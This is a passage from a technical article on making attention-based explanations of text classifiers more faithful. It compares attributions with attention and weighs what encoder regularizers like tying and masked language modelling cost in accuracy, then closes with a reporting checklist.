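A developer who is unhappy with an attention heat map can keep the classifier and explain its predictions in another way. This doesn't reduce accuracy, so it makes sense to try it before retraining.

### Keeping the classifier and changing the explanation

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that people who use attention as an explanation are usually developers who want to know which words mattered most. They argue that input attributions, such as gradients or leave-one-out scores, suit this purpose better. An attribution covers the whole computation from word embeddings to output, while attention weights describe only one point in it, where the hidden states may already mix information from several words. Attention weights need no extra computation, but a gradient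 needs only one backward pass and a line of code. Leave-one-out, which erases each of $T$ words in turn, takes $T + 1$ forward passes.

Bastings and Filippova concede that erased texts are unusual inputs, that some attribution methods are unreliable, and that a list of word scores can't show how words interact. They also limit their argument to this purpose and this user. Attribution methods aren't always more faithful than attention. In Madsen and colleagues' retraining test, attention beat integrated gradients by a wide margin on the Diabetes dataset.

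Results from Chrysostomou and Aletras show how much a developer can gain without retraining. The table gives the average share of words they had to delete before the label changed, across five encoders and two attention mechanisms (lower is better). The first three columns of scores come from unmodified classifiers, and the last from classifiers retrained with task-scaling.

| Dataset | Attention | Integrated gradients | Attention × gradient | Attention × gradient, retrained |
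|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| AG News | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| IMDB | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Anemia | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

On SST and AG News, switching from attention to integrated gradients brings nearly all of the improvement. The tweets are the only dataset where most of the improvement requires retraining, and the retrained classifier's predictions there had probably become easier to flip in general.

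Integrated gradients did worse with BERT than the averages suggest, needing about half the words on SST. Other attributions work better on transformers. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* compared several on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. On SST, raw attention from the classification position had a comprehensiveness of 0.134, against 0.070 for random scores. Multiplying the attention by its positive gradient raised this to 0.227, about the same as SHAP (0.219), which needs many more passes through the network. The product scored higher than SHAP on IMDB (0.236 against 0.178) and lower on AG News (0.144 against 0.163). Erasure scores are safer to use when comparing explanations of the same classifier, as here, but these results come from only one trained classifier per dataset, so developers should repeat the comparison on their own classifiers.

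Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, instead search for the best attention map that a transformer already contains. A developer can average or multiply the heads, or pick one, do the same with the layers, and read word scores from the resulting matrix in four ways. For BERT-base, with 12 heads and 12 layers, this gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 maps. They replace each word in turn with an unknown-word placeholder and score each map by

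$$\mathrm{RFT} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{v_t}{\mathrm{rank}_t}$$

where $\mathrm{rank}_t$ is the word's place in the map's ranking and $v_t$ is the fall in the predicted probability. For words with a negative score, $v_t$ is the rise instead.

Choosing a new attention map for every text makes little sense, because the values $v_t$ are leave-one-out scores. Ranking the words by those scores would give the highest possible RFT, so the search only approximates an attribution that is already available. The search took 132 seconds per film review, compared with 3.5 for integrated gradients.

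The faster version is more useful. It chooses one combination on an initial set of texts and keeps it for later ones, which takes about 0.01 seconds per review. With BERT, it scored higher than the usual averaged attention in all ten comparisons and higher than integrated gradients in seven. Each result comes from a single run and uses the same measure that selected the map, so the developer should confirm the choice with another test.

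Retraining is worth considering when no explanation of the existing classifier beats random rankings by a useful margin, or when an application has to display attention weights. It is also necessary when a good attribution shows that the classifier relies on the wrong words, since a better explanation can't fix that reliance. Retraining may also improve other attributions. According to Tutek, follow-up research found that word-level regularization made gradient-based explanations more faithful.

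### What the encoder regularizers cost

The next table shows how much each method changed the score of a recurrent classifier with additive attention, in percentage points relative to the method's own base model. Tutek and Šnajder report F1 for the first three methods, Mohankumar and colleagues report accuracy for the next two, and Chrysostomou and Aletras report F1 averaged over the labels for the last, so small differences between these groups mean little.

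| Method | SST | IMDB | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated embeddings | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Hidden-state tying | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Masked language modelling | −1.4 | −0.8 | −2.7 |
| Diversity penalty | −1.8 | −1.0 | +1.6 |
| Orthogonalized LSTM | −1.7 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| Task-scaling, linear | +4 | −1 | −2 |

Tying lowered F1 by an average of 0.8 points across Tutek and Šnajder's five datasets and two attention mechanisms, and masked language modelling lowered it by 1.2. Each method lowered F1 in nine of the ten combinations, so the drop is probably real, though small. Concatenation barely lowered F1, but it also did little to stop context leaking into the hidden states.

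The importance of a one-point loss depends on how many errors the base model makes. On AG News, tying lowered F1 from 95.9 to 95.0. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the error rate rises from 4.1% to 5.0%, or by about a fifth. On IMDB, the larger loss of 1.2 points raises the error rate by only a tenth, because the base model makes more errors there.

### A worked choice between tying and masked language modelling

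Suppose a developer wants the classifier that depends most on its attention weights, but can accept only a fixed loss of accuracy. These are Tutek and Šnajder's figures for additive attention, where the drop is how far F1 falls after shuffling the weights.

| Model | F1, IMDB | Drop, IMDB | F1, Anemia | Drop, Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 88.3 | 13.4 | 92.4 | 22.4 |
| Tying | 87.1 | 43.3 | 91.3 | 27.6 |
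| Masked language modelling | 87.5 | 26.5 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

A developer who accepts a loss of one point would choose masked language modelling on IMDB and keep the base model on Anemia. With a limit of two points, tying wins on both datasets. With a limit of three, tying still wins on IMDB, but masked language modelling wins on Anemia. There is no best method apart from the dataset and the limit. (The drop stands in here for a faithfulness score, because nobody has published erasure scores for these models. A real decision should use erasure margins over random words.)

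The choice on IMDB also hangs on a gap of 0.4 points in F1, which is about 17 reviews out of 4,363. Tutek and Šnajder averaged five runs but did not publish the spread. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

With $s = 0.5$ points and five runs of each model, the standard error of the difference between two models' mean accuracies is 0.32 points. The 1.2-point gap between the base model and tying is almost four standard errors, but the 0.4-point gap between the two regularizers is barely more than one. Bringing the standard error down to 0.2 points would take 13 runs of each model. The standard deviation could well be larger than 0.5 points, since Chrysostomou and Aletras say only that theirs do not exceed one point.

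More training runs don't make up for a small test set. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 382 texts, so each text accounts for about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy, however often the developer retrains.

### Setting the strength

Tutek and Šnajder tried tying strengths $\delta$ of 1, 10, 20 and 30, and Tutek's thesis adds 0.1, 0.3 and 3. Both works use masked language modelling weights $\eta$ of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 5.

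These ranges are only a starting point. The tying penalty depends on the squared distance from the embeddings, so embeddings on a different scale need a different $\delta$. The thesis prints $\delta$ twice, once inside the penalty and once in front of it. Taken literally, this squares the strength, so a $\delta$ of 10 would act as 100. Anyone reproducing the results will need to know which version the code uses.

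Tutek found that datasets with longer texts need smaller weights. For masked language modelling, this is because the loss adds up over the masked words. An average SST sentence has between two and three masked words, and an average Anemia record has 289. At $\eta = 0.1$ and a loss of 9.9 per blind guess, the auxiliary loss starts at about 2.5 on SST and 286 on Anemia, while the classification loss starts at about 0.69 on both. Dividing the auxiliary loss by the number of masked words removes this dependence on length. Tutek reports the same pattern for tying, where the penalty is already an average over words, but doesn't explain it.

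To choose a strength, the developer can train several models at each value, including zero, and plot their validation accuracy against a faithfulness score. The training loss must not optimize that score, which rules out mutual information for tying, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency for UNIREX. A suitable score for tying would be how much better attention does than randomly chosen words in an erasure test.

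In an invented example, strengths of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 give F1 scores of 88.4, 88.2, 87.9, 87.0 and 84.1, and margins of 0.12, 0.21, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.22. A strength of 3 is the sensible choice, because raising it to 10 lowers F1 by another 0.9 points and increases the margin by only 0.01, while 30 is worse on both measures. The developer should then retrain the model at the chosen strength from new random starting points and use the test set only once, because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is.

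### Failures that accuracy may not reveal

Dot-product attention can stay uniform throughout training when the query vector's starting values are too small. For hidden states of 300 numbers, PyTorch's defaults are about 30 times smaller than the values that fixed the problem for Tutek and Šnajder. They suspect that such small values shrink the differences between attention scores until the softmax gives every word nearly the same weight. A classifier can still learn many tasks from a plain average, so its accuracy may look normal. The problem shows up as an attention entropy close to its maximum on nearly every text, together with an F1 that doesn't change at all when the weights are shuffled.

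An auxiliary loss that is too strong is easier to notice, because the classifier does poorly even on its training texts. Gradient clipping, which Tutek and Šnajder also used, is a less obvious cause of this poor performance. If clipping limits the length of the combined gradient, a very large word-prediction gradient causes the classification part to be scaled down too. Logging the size of each loss's gradient separately shows whether this is happening.

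Deeper recurrent networks gave the strangest results. The table shows the drop in F1 under shuffled additive attention, with "MLM" for masked language modelling.

| LSTM layers | AG News, base | AG News, MLM | IMDB, base | IMDB, MLM | 20 Newsgroups, base | 20 Newsgroups, MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 13.4 | 26.5 | 14.1 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 21.7 | 5.6 | 35.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 62.5 | 1.4 | 84.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 |

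Adding layers made the base models steadily less sensitive. With masked language modelling, the drop on AG News fell from 6.6 to 3.8 and then jumped to 62.5 with three layers, while on 20 Newsgroups it kept falling. The jump did not show in the ordinary F1, where the three-layer AG News model scored 95.8 with its learned weights, almost the same as the base model's 95.9.

Shuffling left the IMDB model with an F1 of 2.6, so it labelled nearly every review negative. This is the threshold effect again, and it suggests that a jump can be weak evidence that attention has become more faithful. An average of 62.5 could also come from a few runs that collapsed and others that barely changed, so developers should look at each run separately. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive.

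### Whether accuracy has to fall

On the training data, some loss is unavoidable in theory. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that minimise the classification loss alone, and $\theta_\lambda$ those that minimise the total loss at strength $\lambda$. Since each is the best for its own objective,

$$0 \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\theta_\lambda) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\theta_0) \;\le\; \lambda\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}(\theta_\lambda)\big]$$

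The regularized model can't fit the training labels better than the base model, and its loss on those labels is higher by at most $\lambda$ times the reduction in the extra term. Both results assume that each model minimizes its training objective, which real training does only approximately. More importantly, the bound doesn't apply to new texts, where a model that fits its training data less closely may do better.

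The published gains on new texts are mostly weak evidence that this happens. With additive attention, tying and masked language modelling raised F1 on 20 Newsgroups by 0.5 and 0.6 points, each equivalent to about two texts. Task-scaling raised the score of Chrysostomou and Aletras's LSTM on SST from 75 to 79, but the base model was poor compared with Tutek and Šnajder's unregularized LSTM, which scored 84.2 on the same collection. Better tuning alone might therefore have brought the same gain or more.

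The Anemia results are more convincing. Mohankumar and colleagues gained about 1.6 points there with both the diversity penalty and the orthogonalized LSTM. Madsen and colleagues' masked fine-tuning didn't reduce RoBERTa's performance on intact texts. A trade-off therefore isn't inevitable, but a developer should plan to lose one or two points and treat a gain as luck until it recurs in more runs.

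Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how people use the classifier. Tutek argues for interpretable models even if they perform somewhat worse, partly because explanations can expose artefacts in the training data. This argument holds only if the explanations have become more faithful. If a developer gives up a point of accuracy for a heat map that is more convincing but equally unfaithful, the classifier is less accurate and its explanations are more likely to mislead people.

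### Transformers and language-model classifiers

Results from small recurrent networks are a poor guide to fine-tuned transformers. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiments, the convolutional form of task-scaling helped four of the five encoders, but not BERT. When words were ranked by attention × gradient, the share deleted before the label changed fell from 0.44 to 0.18 for an LSTM but rose from 0.52 to 0.57 for BERT. The linear form lowered BERT's share to 0.29, but BERT's F1 on SST fell by about two points, whereas the LSTM's had risen.

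The methods also require a layer that averages hidden states, which a standard BERT classifier lacks. Tutek adds that tuning an extra penalty is especially time-consuming for large models. Trying all seven of his nonzero tying strengths with three kinds of distance, plus a base model, would take 110 training runs at five runs each. That is feasible for a small LSTM, but for a large transformer it may take more computation than the explanation is worth.

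Transformers, like earlier models, mix information from different words, so their attention weights still need testing, but the remedies developed for earlier models apply less well to them. For a fine-tuned transformer in 2026, it is reasonable to start with masked fine-tuning so that erasure tests are valid, then compare several attributions with random rankings, and try a regularizer only if all the attributions do badly.

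Small recurrent models still have some uses. On the long Anemia records, Chrysostomou and Aletras's LSTM reached an F1 of 0.87 to 0.89, while BERT reached only 0.82 to 0.84 because it could read at most 512 word pieces. Transformers with longer inputs have since removed that advantage, but a developer who already runs an LSTM on long records can still apply the 2020 methods directly.

A developer who classifies texts by prompting a hosted language model usually can't add a loss or read the hidden states. The developer can still run erasure tests if the service returns label probabilities, and can count label changes even if it doesn't. With open weights, a developer can fine-tune the model to explain itself more faithfully, as Doi and colleagues did, but should check its accuracy each time.

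Developers still need to test their own classifiers, even when a method has published scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions, and that their results on faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. Later changes to the training may also affect faithfulness. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* investigates whether removing bias from a classifier affects the faithfulness of its explanations, which an earlier study of debiasing and explanations had not examined. Until such effects are better understood, developers should repeat the tests after every retraining.

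### A reporting checklist

1. Describe the encoder, the number of layers, the attention mechanism and its starting values, and say which scores users will see as the explanation.
2. Give the results of a base model tuned with equal care, and the best attribution found without retraining.
3. Write out the extra loss, say whether it adds up or averages over words, and list every strength tried and the rule for choosing one.
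4. Report accuracy for each run, with the average, the spread and the number of test texts. Include runs that failed.
5. Report the attention replacement test using accuracy or the Brier score as well as F1, along with the average attention entropy.
6. Report erasure results as margins over random words, for both the base and the regularized model.
7. Include at least one faithfulness measure that played no part in training or in choosing the strength.
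8. State the computing cost of training, tuning and producing each explanation.
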